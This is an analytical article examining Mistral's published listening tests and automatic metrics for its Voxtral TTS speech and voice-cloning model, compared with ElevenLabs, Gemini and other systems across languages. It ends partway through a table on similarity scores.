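In its launch post, Mistral claims "superior naturalness" over ElevenLabs Flash v2.5. Listeners preferred Voxtral TTS, though by a modest margin for flagship voices. Mistral has published only this overall preference, which may have had more to do with emotion than with naturalness. Ayllon and colleagues found the two distinct, since a model can sound clean and still fail to convey the emotion.

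ElevenLabs had acknowledged that Flash has less emotional depth than its slower Turbo models. Six in seven of the test's prompts were emotional, so Voxtral TTS could have beaten Flash even if the two sounded equally natural when reading plain text. The flagship result therefore supports only the claim that listeners somewhat preferred Voxtral TTS on a set of mostly emotional lines.

Mistral also says Voxtral TTS is "at parity" with v3 in quality, and mentions emotion steering in the same sentence. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI just released a text-to-speech model it says beats ElevenLabs* (2026) reported this as parity in emotional expressiveness, which is closer to what the test measured. A win rate of 51.0% is consistent with parity, but the margin of error is wide enough that either model could have a noticeable lead.

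Even if the true figure were exactly 50%, it would apply only to Voxtral TTS with an emotional recording against v3 with a tag. Many buyers would have only one ordinary recording of their chosen speaker, so the most useful test for them would be Voxtral TTS with a neutral clip against v3 with tags. Mistral didn't publish that test. The implicit setting uses the neutral clip but removes the tags. I'd guess v3 would have won the missing test, since it would have its tags and wouldn't be up against an emotional recording, but there are no votes to confirm this.

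Liu and colleagues write that Voxtral TTS "consistently outperforms both ElevenLabs models" in the implicit setting. That fits the two percentages reasonably well, but it is too confident about v3, since the 55.4% against that model may not be a real lead.

### Gemini's lead, and who reported it

Liu and colleagues state that Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS was the strongest model in the flagship test. Mistral never compared Gemini with ElevenLabs directly, so this ranking rests on how each rival did against Voxtral TTS, but Gemini was the only one that beat it. This Gemini model was Google's everyday option, not its Pro model.

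Readers of the launch coverage could easily have missed that Gemini beat Voxtral TTS both times. The text of Mistral's launch post doesn't mention Gemini. Liu and colleagues write in their conclusion that listeners preferred Voxtral TTS to "API baselines" (commercial models that developers use over the internet), without making an exception for Gemini, which was one of them. Slator described Voxtral TTS as broadly on par with ElevenLabs when users control the emotion and better when the model infers it, but left out the Gemini result.

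Hume AI's benchmark didn't include Voxtral TTS, but it gives some independent evidence that Gemini is good at conveying emotion. For the benchmark, Ayllon and colleagues tested 31 system configurations and collected more than 250,000 ratings of expressiveness, covering both emotions requested in a prompt and emotions the model had to infer. Gemini 3.1 Flash came first, with 3.64 out of 5, and preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro were also in the top five. Gemini's lead in Mistral's test is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the four voices and 77 texts used there.

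Producers also need a character's voice to stay consistent. None of the Gemini models made Ayllon and colleagues' top five for voice identity, which measures whether a speaker still sounds like the same person when shouting, whispering or changing mood. Mistral's listeners compared two versions of one text at a time, so they had little reason to notice if a character's voice changed from one line to the next.

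### Neutral reading and other languages

The flagship test covered only English and French, the languages of the ready-made voices that Mistral advertised in its Studio at launch. Mistral pooled the votes for all four voices, so a good result in one language could hide a poor one in the other.

Voxtral TTS could also have done worse on neutral prompts than on the test as a whole, because only 11 of the 77 prompts were neutral and they had little effect on the total. If ties were equally common for both kinds of prompt and Voxtral TTS beat Flash v2.5 in 60% of the comparisons with emotional prompts, its win rate on neutral prompts would have to be about 48% to give the published total of 58.3%. Listeners could therefore have slightly preferred Flash for neutral reading.

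Publishing the neutral results separately would help only a little. If listeners heard each prompt in one voice, 11 neutral prompts and three annotators would produce 33 votes, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. Only a test built mainly from neutral texts would settle the question.

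## Whose voice clones did listeners prefer in each language?

Listeners clearly preferred Voxtral TTS's clones to those of ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 in five of the nine languages. The other four results were closer, and in Dutch the two models were almost level.

The win rates below come from Liu and colleagues' paper, *Voxtral TTS*. The ranges are estimates from the earlier margin formula, assuming 180 untied votes per language. The last column doubles the margin to allow for annotators' personal tastes.

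| Language | Voxtral TTS win rate | Estimated 95% range | Range with doubled margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 87.8% | 83–93% | 78–97% |
| Hindi | 79.8% | 74–86% | 68–92% |
| Portuguese | 74.4% | 68–81% | 62–87% |
| Arabic | 72.9% | 66–79% | 60–86% |
| German | 72.0% | 65–79% | 59–85% |
| English | 60.8% | 54–68% | 47–75% |
| Italian | 57.1% | 50–64% | 43–72% |
| French | 54.4% | 47–62% | 40–69% |
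| Dutch | 49.4% | 42–57% | 35–64% |
| Overall | 68.4% | 66–71% | 64–73% |

A figure caption in the paper supports the assumption behind these ranges. It gives 60 text prompts for the cloning test, which almost certainly means 60 per language. If Mistral had split 60 prompts among nine languages, each language would have had about 40 votes at most, too few to produce the published Dutch figure.

Spanish, Hindi, Portuguese, Arabic and German average about 77%, while English, Italian, French and Dutch average about 55%. No language falls between 61% and 72%. The pooled figure of 68.4% and the plain average of the nine languages, 67.6%, are both in that gap, so neither describes a typical language.

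### Does Voxtral TTS match or beat Flash everywhere?

Voxtral TTS has a clear lead in Spanish, Hindi, Portuguese, Arabic and German, even with the margins doubled. It probably leads in English too, but this assumes the annotators' votes are close to independent. Italian is borderline. If both Italian speakers' clones read every prompt, there would be up to 360 votes, and the lead would be just large enough to count as clear. The French lead would not be clear even with that many votes, and Voxtral TTS has no lead in Dutch.

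Mistral found no language in which Voxtral TTS clearly lost to Flash. Liu and colleagues go further, writing that it "matches or outperforms" Flash in every language. But "matches" is too strong for Dutch, where Voxtral's true win rate could plausibly be as low as 42%.

The paper also reports "significantly better results" for both high-resource languages, which have plenty of training data, and low-resource languages, which have little. Results were strong in Arabic and Hindi, the paper's low-resource examples, and more mixed in the high-resource languages. Voxtral TTS did very well in Spanish and German, but its English and French results ranked sixth and eighth of the nine languages.

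Accent could explain some of this. Mistral chose speakers of native dialects and, according to its launch post, asked listeners to consider accent. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic vary a lot between countries, and a native speaker would quickly notice a clone with the wrong regional accent. ElevenLabs warns that its instant clones may not reproduce uncommon accents well. Mistral hasn't said which dialects it tested, so this is only a possibility.

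### Did likeness or naturalness decide the vote?

Mistral's listeners gave only one overall answer, so the 87.8% preference for Voxtral TTS in Spanish could mean that its clones sounded more like the speakers, read the text more naturally, or both. Likeness probably helped, since Mistral's computed similarity scores favour Voxtral TTS in every language, but those scores can't show why a listener chose one clip over another.

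A model can do better on one of these qualities and worse on another, as *HeyGen Voice* (2026) shows. HeyGen, which sells AI-generated talking videos, compared its own cloning model with products from ElevenLabs, Cartesia and Inworld. Like Mistral's test, this is a vendor's own study, but HeyGen asked about similarity, naturalness, accent and clarity separately. It used 245 pairs of reference clips and scripts in five languages and collected five ratings per question for each pair. In 103 of the pairs, the clip and the script were in different languages.

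HeyGen's model has two settings. "Voice-clone" keeps the speaker's timbre, accent and rhythm but takes the delivery and the sound of the room from a picture, which in this test showed a podcast studio. "Full-clone" also keeps the delivery and room sound of the original recording. The table shows HeyGen's share of the votes, excluding ties.

| Question | Voice-clone against ElevenLabs v4 | Voice-clone against Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | Full-clone against ElevenLabs v4 |
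|---|---|---|---|
| More similar to the reference? | 43.1% | 22.7% | 63.0% |
| More natural? | 50.2% | 69.6% | 43.9% |
| More native accent? | 55.7% | 77.8% | 45.8% |
| Clearer recording? | 78.4% | 86.6% | 65.5% |

HeyGen's voice-clone setting lost badly to Cartesia on similarity but won easily on everything else. If listeners had answered one combined question instead, either system could have won, depending on how much they cared about similarity.

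HeyGen's choice of reference clips partly caused this conflict. Most were recorded on everyday devices in ordinary rooms, so a clone that sounded like a studio recording sounded less like the clip. Mistral used high-quality recordings, so its listeners probably faced it less often. But Mistral found a similar conflict while tuning Voxtral TTS, when following the clip more closely made the model worse at expressing the emotion in the text.

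HeyGen also compared ElevenLabs v4 directly with Cartesia, and it had less reason to favour either. Paid listeners found ElevenLabs more natural in 66.3% of untied votes, but found Cartesia closer to the reference in 61.6%. In a separate blind test, HeyGen's users heard clones of their own voices from all three companies and picked one to use. Of 6,153 votes, Cartesia received 35.3%, ElevenLabs 23.0%, and HeyGen the rest.

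The people choosing a voice to represent themselves therefore preferred the system that paid listeners had found more faithful over the one those listeners had found more natural. Mistral's annotators were judging other people's voices, so they may have weighed faithfulness and naturalness differently from a customer who wants a copy of their own voice.

### Why was Flash the only opponent?

Mistral published no listening test of its voice clones against ElevenLabs v3 or any Google model. Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS accepted only text as input, so it could not clone a voice from a recording.

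Google did have a separate cloning product around that time, Instant Custom Voice, which needed up to 10 seconds of audio, according to Google Cloud's *Chirp 3*. It covered all nine of Voxtral's languages, but Google Cloud restricted access to it. Each speaker also had to record a set consent statement, which would have been hard to obtain from 18 well-known people. Google has since added cloning to Gemini itself, using a reference recording and a consent recording, according to its guide to the Gemini 3.8 speech models.

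The absence of v3 is harder to explain. ElevenLabs supported instant clones in v3 from the alpha onwards and recommended them over its professional clones, which it had not yet fully adapted to the model. Mistral had evidently made v3 clones, because Liu and colleagues report computed similarity scores for v3 in all nine languages. They could have played such clones to listeners, but they report no such test and don't explain why.

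The test also leaves out professional voice cloning, in which ElevenLabs trains a model further on one speaker's recordings. ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning* recommends about 30 minutes of audio for this, says the quality is substantially higher than that of instant clones, and suggests it for most commercial products where quality matters. The omission was reasonable because Mistral was testing zero-shot cloning. But a company that wants to clone one spokesperson can usually record half an hour of speech, and it can't tell from Mistral's test which service to buy.

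### Did Flash have enough audio to work from?

Liu and colleagues show Voxtral TTS cloning voices from clips of 3 to 30 seconds. ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning* recommends one to two minutes of audio, although the ElevenLabs app accepts as little as 10 seconds in total.

Mistral describes its reference clips only as "short". If Flash received the same clips as Voxtral TTS, it probably had half the recommended minimum amount of audio or less. The comparison would be fair for someone with only a few seconds of recorded speech, such as a game studio working from an old recording. But most people who clone their own voice can easily record a minute, and Flash might do better for them than it did in Mistral's test.

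The shortness of the recordings may not have mattered much. ElevenLabs says that a recording's quality is more important than its length and that some users get excellent results from 30 seconds, and Mistral's recordings were of high quality. Repeating the test with 10-second and one-minute clips of the same speakers would show how much of Voxtral's lead depends on length.

### Could Mistral clone famous speakers with ElevenLabs?

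Mistral describes the speakers as "recognized" in its paper and their voices as "recognizable" in its launch post. According to ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?*, the company detects and blocks clones that resemble prominent public figures, and is working to extend this to other languages. ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* says the block covers hundreds of candidates, officials, other political figures and celebrities.

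ElevenLabs' block on certain voices probably didn't distort Mistral's results, because it stops people from using a voice and there is no sign that it makes a clone sound worse. Mistral reported results for all nine languages, so it evidently obtained usable clones. The speakers may have been well known without being on ElevenLabs' list, as an audiobook narrator or podcast host might be. If the block forced Mistral to drop some speakers, that would have changed who was in the test but wouldn't obviously have favoured either model.

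ElevenLabs also checks whether users have a right to the voice. Its *Voice cloning* page describes a live voice check for both instant and professional clones, but its safety page mentions technological verification only for professional ones. Mistral hasn't said whether its speakers took part or gave consent.

### What can 18 speakers show about ordinary voices?

With two speakers per language, one unusually good or bad clone can decide a language's result. The Dutch 49.4% could come from nearly even votes for both speakers, or from Voxtral TTS winning 75% of the votes for one and only 24% for the other. In the second case, the better model for Dutch would depend heavily on the voice. Mistral could show which is true by publishing its results for each speaker.

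The overall lead is more secure. If we treat each language as a single observation, differences between speakers and annotators show up in the spread of the nine results, and we don't have to guess the number of votes. The average is then 67.6%, with an uncertainty range of 58% to 77%. That range is much wider than the pooled votes suggest, but all of it is above an even split.

That range still applies to recordings like Mistral's. Well-known speakers are often practised, and a clean recording of a practised speaker is easier to copy than an everyday phone message. Liu and colleagues also found that their default guidance setting works best for high-quality audio such as professional recordings. They suggest that everyday recordings might benefit from a higher setting, but that could flatten emotion again. A customer who uploads a rough clip and keeps the default may therefore get a worse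 clone than Mistral's listeners heard.

A noisy clip would probably make Flash's clones worse too, since ElevenLabs says background noise affects its instant clones. Either model could be affected more, so we can't tell whether Voxtral's lead would grow or shrink.

HeyGen's test, in which ordinary users chose between clones made from their own recordings, is a better guide to measuring listener preference. *HeyGen Voice* counts a vote only if the user played every version. In the two-way comparison with ElevenLabs v4, HeyGen won 62.2% of 8,332 votes, with a margin of error of 1.1 points. The test didn't include Voxtral TTS, and Mistral has published nothing similar.

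### Does the higher win rate show that Voxtral TTS generalises better?

Liu and colleagues conclude that Voxtral TTS is "a far more generalizable model", able to capture a diverse range of users' voices, because its result was higher in the cloning test (68.4%) than in the flagship test (58.3%). Mistral goes further in its launch post, saying the result highlights how the model adapts instantly to any voice.

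However, the flagship test covered only English and French. The comparison looks very different when we separate those two languages from the other seven:

| Test against Flash v2.5 | Voxtral TTS win rate |
|---|---|
| Flagship voices, English and French | 58.3% |
| Cloned voices, average of English and French | 57.6% |
| Cloned voices, average of the other seven languages | 70.5% |

In English and French, Voxtral TTS did about as well with cloned voices as with flagship voices. Three of the four flagship voices were English, and if English had the same weight in the cloning average, the average would rise only to 59.2%. The rise therefore comes from languages that Mistral left out of the flagship test. Flash may be weaker in Spanish or Hindi with any voice.

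Even a rise within the same languages would be hard to interpret, because a win rate depends on both models. Voxtral TTS has much the same task in both tests, since its flagship voices are also reference clips, but Flash switches from ready-made voices to clones. If Flash's clones were worse, Voxtral's win rate would rise without Voxtral TTS sounding any better. The listeners' task also changed, because they had to consider likeness to a reference clip only in the cloning test.

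The English and French results support a smaller claim, that Voxtral's advantage over Flash didn't shrink noticeably when it had to copy a voice someone else chose. To test whether Voxtral has a special ability to adapt to new voices, Mistral would need to compare flagship voices in the other seven languages as well. If Voxtral TTS also won about 70% of those comparisons, its strong cloning results would reflect how the two models handle those languages, not a special ability to adapt.

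## Does a cloned voice stay the same when it changes language?

Nobody has published a listening test of whether a voice cloned with Voxtral TTS stays the same when it changes language. Mistral says the model can use a reference clip in one language to generate speech in another, which is called cross-lingual cloning, and it has published a demonstration. But neither its launch post nor Liu and colleagues' paper, *Voxtral TTS*, reports a listening test of this ability.

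The cloning test in nine languages doesn't measure whether a voice stays the same across languages, because Mistral cloned each of the 18 speakers only in their own language. A company therefore can't use even the strong Spanish result to predict how an English-speaking spokesperson would sound in Spanish.

Tests of other models suggest that the answer depends on whether "the same voice" includes the speaker's accent, because a clone that keeps the accent can't also sound like a native speaker of the new language.

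### What Mistral claimed and demonstrated

According to Mistral's launch post, Voxtral TTS can clone a voice across languages, although Mistral didn't explicitly train it to. In Mistral's example, a French reference clip and English text produce English speech with a French accent. Mistral calls the result natural and suggests using the model for speech translation. One program would transcribe what a person says, another would translate the text, and Voxtral TTS would read the translation in that person's voice. Visitors to the post can click on a speaker to try this, but Mistral chose the speakers, and the post includes no rival model's output for comparison.

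Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told VentureBeat that the model can use a 10-second clip of his French-accented voice to read a German text aloud in German, and that the result sounds like him, accent included. The article doesn't specify which language he speaks in the clip.

In both examples the cloned voice keeps the speaker's accent, and Mistral presents this as a feature. Its documentation lists accent among the things a clone captures, and its product page for speech offers speech in a language the speaker never spoke, "with their accent and identity intact".

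Press coverage broadened the claim. VentureBeat wrote that the model could support translation that preserves a speaker's identity, and mentioned using one voice for sales in several markets. Four days after the release, Çıtak (2026), in *Mistral unveils open source TTS model for voice agents*, wrote that Voxtral TTS "can switch languages without losing voice characteristics", which would help with dubbing and real-time translation. Çıtak cites no test for this. The sentence also omits the French accent, so readers could easily assume the clone sounds like a native speaker of the new language.

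VentureBeat's article also says, accurately, that Mistral's side-by-side test ran "across all nine supported languages", but a reader who has just read about Stock's German clone might assume the test covered clones like his.

### What counts as the same voice?

At least four things make a voice recognisable, and a clone can keep some of them and lose others:

- **Timbre** is the basic sound of a voice, which depends largely on the speaker's throat, mouth and vocal folds. It changes little between languages.
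- **Accent** is how the speaker pronounces and stresses words.
- **Rhythm** includes pace, pauses and the length of syllables. Some of it belongs to the speaker and some to the language. French syllables are fairly even in length, for example, while English speakers stretch the stressed ones.
- **Emotional manner** is how the speaker sounds when pleased, bored or annoyed.

Suppose a French woman's cloned voice reads the English sentence "I think this ship leaves on Thursday." One version keeps her accent, so "think" sounds close to "sink" and "ship" close to "sheep". Another has the same timbre but a native London accent. Friends who have heard her speak English would probably say the first version sounds more like her, but English listeners asked to pick the better pronunciation would choose the second.

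Listeners in Mistral's cloning test give a single combined answer, so either a clone that keeps the speaker's accent or one that sounds native could win. These two goals rarely conflict when the clip and the text are in the same language. If a clone of a native Spanish speaker reads Spanish, matching the speaker's accent also makes it sound native.

Listeners asked about naturalness would probably favour the London version. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) found that listeners rated foreign-accented speech as less natural even when told to judge it as non-native speech. The recordings kept most of the real speakers' pronunciation and rhythm, so poor synthesis doesn't explain the low ratings. Accent mattered less when the question was about "human-likeness" instead. Mistral may be right that its French-accented English sounds like a real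 French person, but the clone could still lose a vote on naturalness.

The claim that a cloned voice keeps someone's accent in a language they have never spoken is also hard to check, because there is no recording of them speaking it. The model has to predict the accent. A standard French accent in English might convince most listeners, even if the speaker's own English would sound quite different.

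Whether a cloned voice should keep its accent depends on the use. In a translated meeting, keeping the accent may be fine, because participants mainly need to understand the speakers and tell them apart. Mistral's product page recommends the model for live translation that preserves accent, which fits its own examples. A language-learning app needs native pronunciation. Most film dubbing does too, because the characters are usually native speakers in the story, although a French character in an English film might need the accent. A company that wants one voice for all its markets probably wants the same timbre without the accent, and Mistral has shown no example of that.

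### Why the accent probably comes along

The way Mistral trained Voxtral TTS probably explains this. Each training example contained a reference clip, a transcript of some other speech, and a recording of that speech for the model to reproduce. The model never received a transcript of the reference clip. Users can therefore supply a clip in a different language from the text without changing the input format.

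Since Mistral didn't explicitly train for cross-lingual cloning, the clip and the target recording were presumably in the same language in nearly all of these examples. Copying the accent was always correct when the languages matched, so a model that learned to do this from French speakers reading French would probably carry the accent into English too.

Developers can train a model to separate the two. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *X-Voice*, describe a small cloning model for 30 languages, including all of Voxtral's except Hindi and Arabic. They gave the model a label for the language it should speak, then compared word error rates for versions trained with and without it. With an English clip and Chinese text, the rate was 6.03% without the label. Attaching the label only to the text barely changed it (6.05%), but also feeding the label into the part of the model that shapes the sound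 over time cut the rate to 1.87%. With an Italian clip and Chinese text, the rate fell from 7.37% without the label to 2.93% with the label in both places.

Liu and colleagues describe only the clip and the text as inputs to Voxtral TTS, with no language label. Its error rates may still differ from those of the unlabelled version of X-Voice. X-Voice takes most languages as phonetic symbols, which look similar across languages, whereas Voxtral TTS takes ordinary text and was built from a language model that can presumably distinguish German from English. Identifying the language may be enough for Voxtral TTS to get the words right, but not to remove the accent.

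### What X-Voice's listeners rated

Xu and colleagues also wrote separate listening questions for likeness and pronunciation. They recruited 10 native speakers per language and used 20 recordings in each. Listeners gave two scores from 1 to 5:

- The similarity score covers how well the voice matches the reference speaker's timbre. The instructions tell listeners to consider voice quality, intonation and background sound, and to ignore differences in language.
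- The intelligibility score covers pronunciation and rhythm, including how native the speech sounds.

These questions would suit a cross-lingual test well, but Xu and colleagues published listener ratings only for clones that stayed in the same language. For clones that changed language, they published word error rates.

The two scores also overlap somewhat. The similarity instructions include intonation, and the description of the lowest score mentions mismatched "articulatory habits", which are close to accent. Xu and colleagues found that similarity tended to fall slightly in the second version of their model, which works without a transcript of the reference clip. They think its more standard pronunciation made the clones sound less like the speakers. This fits the Dutch results, where intelligibility rose from 4.43 to 4.60 while similarity fell from 3.40 to 3.15. But both scores fell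 in 12 of the 30 languages, so standard pronunciation can't be the whole explanation.

The table gives word error rates for the second version of X-Voice and for Qwen3-TTS, a larger model. Comparing clips in the same language with clips in another language shows how much the change of language raised the error rate.

| Language of speech | Language of clip | X-Voice | Qwen3-TTS |
|---|---|---|---|
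| Italian | Italian | 3.89% | 2.93% |
| Italian | English | 4.70% | 2.69% |
| English | English | 2.29% | 3.89% |
| English | Italian | 2.31% | 2.38% |
| Korean | Korean | 2.40% | 3.64% |
| Korean | English | 3.10% | 12.68% |
| Korean | Russian | 3.00% | 14.15% |

Changing between English and Italian had little effect on either model, but Qwen3-TTS's error rate in Korean more than tripled when the clip was in another language. Xu and colleagues attribute such errors to accents from the source language, which can cause the transcription program to get words wrong. Voxtral TTS doesn't support Korean, but it supports languages as different as Dutch and Arabic, so good results from French to English wouldn't guarantee good results for every pair.

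Word error rates also don't measure whether the voice stayed the same, since a model that ignored the clip and read everything in one clear native voice would score very well.

### What listeners heard when French speakers' clones read English

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a closer match to Mistral's own example in *Closed-Loop Dual-Reference Guidance for Accent Control in Cross-Lingual Voice Cloning*. They used VoxCPM2, an existing model from another developer, to clone French speakers' voices into English, and asked native English listeners about accent and identity separately.

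The method uses two reference clips for each speaker. One is the real French recording. The other is a recording of a native English speaker, altered with voice conversion software to have the French speaker's timbre. The model follows both clips as it generates speech, with about two-thirds of the weight on the French clip and one-third on the English one.

Zheng and colleagues compared this blend with three alternatives. The first, the direct clone, used only the French clip, as in Mistral's example. The second used only the converted English clip. In the third, the model generated English speech without a reference clip, and the conversion software then changed each recording to match the French speaker.

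Seven listeners judged clones of 30 speakers, each reading two texts. The table counts the majority verdicts in those 60 cases.

| Blend compared with | Question | Blend won | Alternative won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct clone | More natural pronunciation | 17 | 4 | 39 |
| Direct clone | More like the speaker | 13 | 16 | 31 |
| Converted clip only | More like the speaker | 39 | 3 | 18 |
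| Conversion of finished speech | More natural pronunciation | 13 | 32 | 15 |
| Conversion of finished speech | More like the speaker | 38 | 5 | 17 |

Listeners preferred the pronunciation in the conversions of finished speech to that in the blend, but thought the conversions sounded much less like the speaker. HeyGen's test showed a similar conflict.

Compared with the direct clone, the blend sounded more native, and listeners didn't detect a clear loss of likeness. However, only 29 of the likeness comparisons had a winner, so the margin of error is about ±18 percentage points, and the test could have missed a moderate loss. Zheng and colleagues also used these 30 speakers to choose how much weight to give each clip, which may have made the result slightly too favourable.

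The other two versions relied more heavily on voice conversion, which copies timbre imperfectly. The conversion probably caused some of the lost likeness to the speakers, so the loss can't be attributed to reduced accent alone.

Automatic scores can't easily separate these causes. When Zheng and colleagues increased the English clip's share to half, similarity to the French speaker fell by 0.111 according to ECAPA-TDNN, the program Mistral uses, but by only 0.020 according to a program trained on Chinese speech. The apparent loss of similarity from removing an accent therefore depends partly on which program measures it.

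These results show that cloning a voice directly from a French clip can leave an accent that listeners notice, and that developers can reduce it without an obvious loss of speaker identity. They come from a different model, so they don't measure how strong Voxtral's French accent is in English.

### Has anyone tested Voxtral TTS across languages?

No published study from 2026 appears to have measured this, with listeners or automatically. The nearest tests leave Voxtral TTS out.

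In *One Voice, Many Tongues*, Abebe and Moslem (2026) compared five other models for an international competition in cross-lingual cloning. They cloned the voices of English-speaking researchers to read scientific texts in Arabic, Chinese and French. In French, Qwen3-TTS had the lowest word error rate, 5.0%, but a similarity score of only 0.533. OmniVoice had a higher error rate, 7.9%, but scored 0.753 for similarity. These figures come from only four speakers, and Abebe and Moslem list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

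In 2025, the data company Toloka published VOX-DUB, a listening test of commercial cross-lingual systems. According to *SpeechCritic* (2026), a study of software for judging speech, three people assessed each pair of recordings on voice, emotion, naturalness, pronunciation and sound quality. VOX-DUB has no overall winner, which makes sense if a film studio and a language school would rank the systems differently. It came out before Voxtral TTS, so it doesn't include that model.

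### A test that would settle it

A decisive test would clone native speakers of each of Voxtral's nine languages and have every cloned voice speak all nine, including the speaker's own. Ten speakers per language would give 90 speakers and 810 combinations of speaker and language.

To test whether a clone keeps the speaker's identity, a listener would hear the original clip, then two clones reading the same sentence in the new language. One would be a clone of the person in the clip, and the other a clone of someone of the same sex, similar age and the same native language. The listener would pick the clone that sounds like the person in the clip. Without this matching, a listener could choose correctly just by noticing, for example, a French accent.

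Suppose listeners picked the right French speaker 90% of the time when the clones spoke French, where guessing would give 50%. If they still scored 85% when the clones spoke English, the voice would have stayed largely the same. A score of 60% would mean that most of what made the speaker recognisable had been lost, even if the English sounded excellent.

Other listeners, all native speakers of the new language, would rate the accent. *Region-Aware Masking for Accent-Robust Cross-Lingual Text-to-Speech* (2026) uses a suitable scale, from 0 for no source-language accent to 5 for a very strong one. Using separate groups would help prevent listeners from confusing the two questions. In *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity* (2026), the same people rated both speaker and accent similarity, and the researchers excluded anyone whose two scores matched in more than 80% of trials because they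 might have been confusing the two.

With two sentences per combination and five listeners per question, the test would need 16,200 answers, not many more than Girard and colleagues collected for their comparison of customer-service voices. Each pair of languages would have 100 answers on identity, giving a margin of error of about 10 points. Combining the eight foreign languages for speakers of one language would reduce the margin to about 3.5 points. These figures don't account for repeated speakers and listeners, so the real margins would be wider.

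Some of the speakers should be bilingual. Real recordings of them in both languages would show how well listeners can recognise a person across languages without cloning, and how strong the speakers' real accents are. The test should also include people who speak only one language, since bilingual speakers may have milder accents.

A comparison of Voxtral TTS with a rival would need to account for accent strength, because a model that keeps a strong accent may score higher on likeness to the speaker for that reason alone. *Accent Analogy Guidance* (2026) compares methods at settings that produce equally strong accents, then checks which sounds more like the speaker. For products without such a setting, accent strength and likeness would need to be reported side by side.

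## Did automatic measurements agree with the listeners?

The automatic measurements only partly agreed with the listeners. Mistral's computed similarity scores favoured Voxtral TTS over ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 in every language, and listeners preferred its clones in most of them. But Voxtral TTS didn't win more votes in the languages where its similarity lead was larger. Word error rates, on which Flash did slightly better overall, matched the votes much more closely.

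The scores below come from Liu and colleagues' paper, *Voxtral TTS*. The nine language rows use a test set from the Chinese company MiniMax, and the last row uses SEED-TTS, a test set from ByteDance. Lower is better for word error rate (WER), and higher is better for UTMOS and similarity.

| Test | Similarity: Voxtral | Flash | v3 | UTMOS: Voxtral | Flash | v3 | WER (%): Voxtral | Flash | v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
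| Arabic | 0.746 | 0.539 | 0.546 | 3.07 | 2.89 | 2.50 | 2.68 | 2.86 | 3.67 |
| German | 0.721 | 0.489 | 0.457 | 3.12 | 3.27 | 2.90 | 0.83 | 1.08 | 0.45 |
| English | 0.786 | 0.489 | 0.484 | 4.30 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Spanish | 0.762 | 0.541 | 0.443 | 3.41 | 2.99 | 3.18 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| French | 0.587 | 0.378 | 0.339 | 2.83 | 2.94 | 2.90 | 3.22 | 2.26 | 2.34 |
| Hindi | 0.839 | 0.679 | 0.707 | 3.56 | 3.35 | 3.56 | 4.99 | 5.08 | 8.71 |
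| Italian | 0.739 | 0.485 | 0.527 | 3.43 | 3.09 | 3.08 | 1.32 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Dutch | 0.720 | 0.598 | 0.397 | 3.89 | 3.68 | 3.53 | 1.99 | 0.83 | 1.52 |
| Portuguese | 0.785 | 0.642 | 0.571 | 3.66 | 3.41 | 3.41 | 1.02 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| SEED-TTS | 0.628 | 0.413 | 0.392 | 4.11 | 4.09 | 3.92 | 1.23 | 0.86 | 1.26 |

Voxtral TTS leads on similarity in all ten tests, by at least 0.12. It also has or ties for the highest UTMOS score in eight. Flash has the lowest word error rate in six tests, and Voxtral TTS has it only in Arabic and Hindi. Many of these differences are tiny. Each language in the MiniMax set has 100 scripts, according to *HeyGen Voice*, so a difference of 0.1 points is probably a word or two.

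Mistral counted the errors with its own transcription program, Voxtral Mini Transcribe v2, and had used a program from the same family to transcribe the training recordings for Voxtral TTS. This could have helped Voxtral TTS slightly if it learned to pronounce words in ways these programs recognise easily.

### How the similarity score works

Mistral used ECAPA-TDNN, a neural network that developers train to tell speakers apart. It turns each recording into a vector, a list of numbers that we can picture as an arrow pointing in some direction. The score is the cosine of the angle between the arrow for the reference clip and the arrow for the clone:

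similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

To find a · b, multiply the matching numbers in the two lists and add the results. |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The real lists are much longer, but for (3, 4) and (4, 3) the score would be (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Voxtral's 0.786 in English corresponds to an angle of about 38 degrees, and Flash's 0.489 to about 61 degrees.

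*Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) points out that similarity scores mean little unless we know how two real recordings of the same person would score. Mistral hasn't published that baseline, and a score of 0.786 doesn't mean that the voices are 79% alike.

Carbonneau and colleagues also examined the vectors that ECAPA-TDNN and six similar programs produce. The vectors held a lot of information about average pitch and timbre, but little about speaking rate, the length of sounds, or how much pitch and loudness vary. A clone could therefore score well while speaking with the wrong rhythm.

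The score also depends on factors unrelated to the speaker. Carbonneau and colleagues compared groups of recordings of the same person, so a program separating the groups by similarity should have been wrong 50% of the time. When one group had the shorter recordings, ECAPA-TDNN's error rate was only 34%. Adding moderate white noise to one group had the same effect, and changing the balance of high and low frequencies could reduce the rate to 38%.

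Noise and frequency balance matter here because the MiniMax set takes its reference clips from Common Voice, a collection of recordings volunteers make on their own equipment. A clone that copies the hiss of a cheap microphone may score higher than a cleaner clone that sounds just as much like the person. This could account for some of Voxtral's lead, but the published scores don't show how much. Common Voice clips are also usually a single sentence, much shorter than the one to two minutes ElevenLabs recommends.

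### Did a larger similarity lead bring more votes?

If similarity scores predicted the votes, Voxtral TTS should have had its highest win rates in the languages where its similarity lead over Flash was largest. The table shows that lead and the win rate from Mistral's cloning test for each language. The average lead is 0.205 and the average win rate is 67.6%.

| Language | Similarity lead | Difference from average | Win rate | Difference from average | Product of differences |
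|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.297 | +0.092 | 60.8% | −6.8 | −0.628 |
| Italian | 0.254 | +0.049 | 57.1% | −10.5 | −0.516 |
| German | 0.232 | +0.027 | 72.0% | +4.4 | +0.118 |
| Spanish | 0.221 | +0.016 | 87.8% | +20.2 | +0.323 |
| French | 0.209 | +0.004 | 54.4% | −13.2 | −0.053 |
| Arabic | 0.207 | +0.002 | 72.9% | +5.3 | +0.011 |
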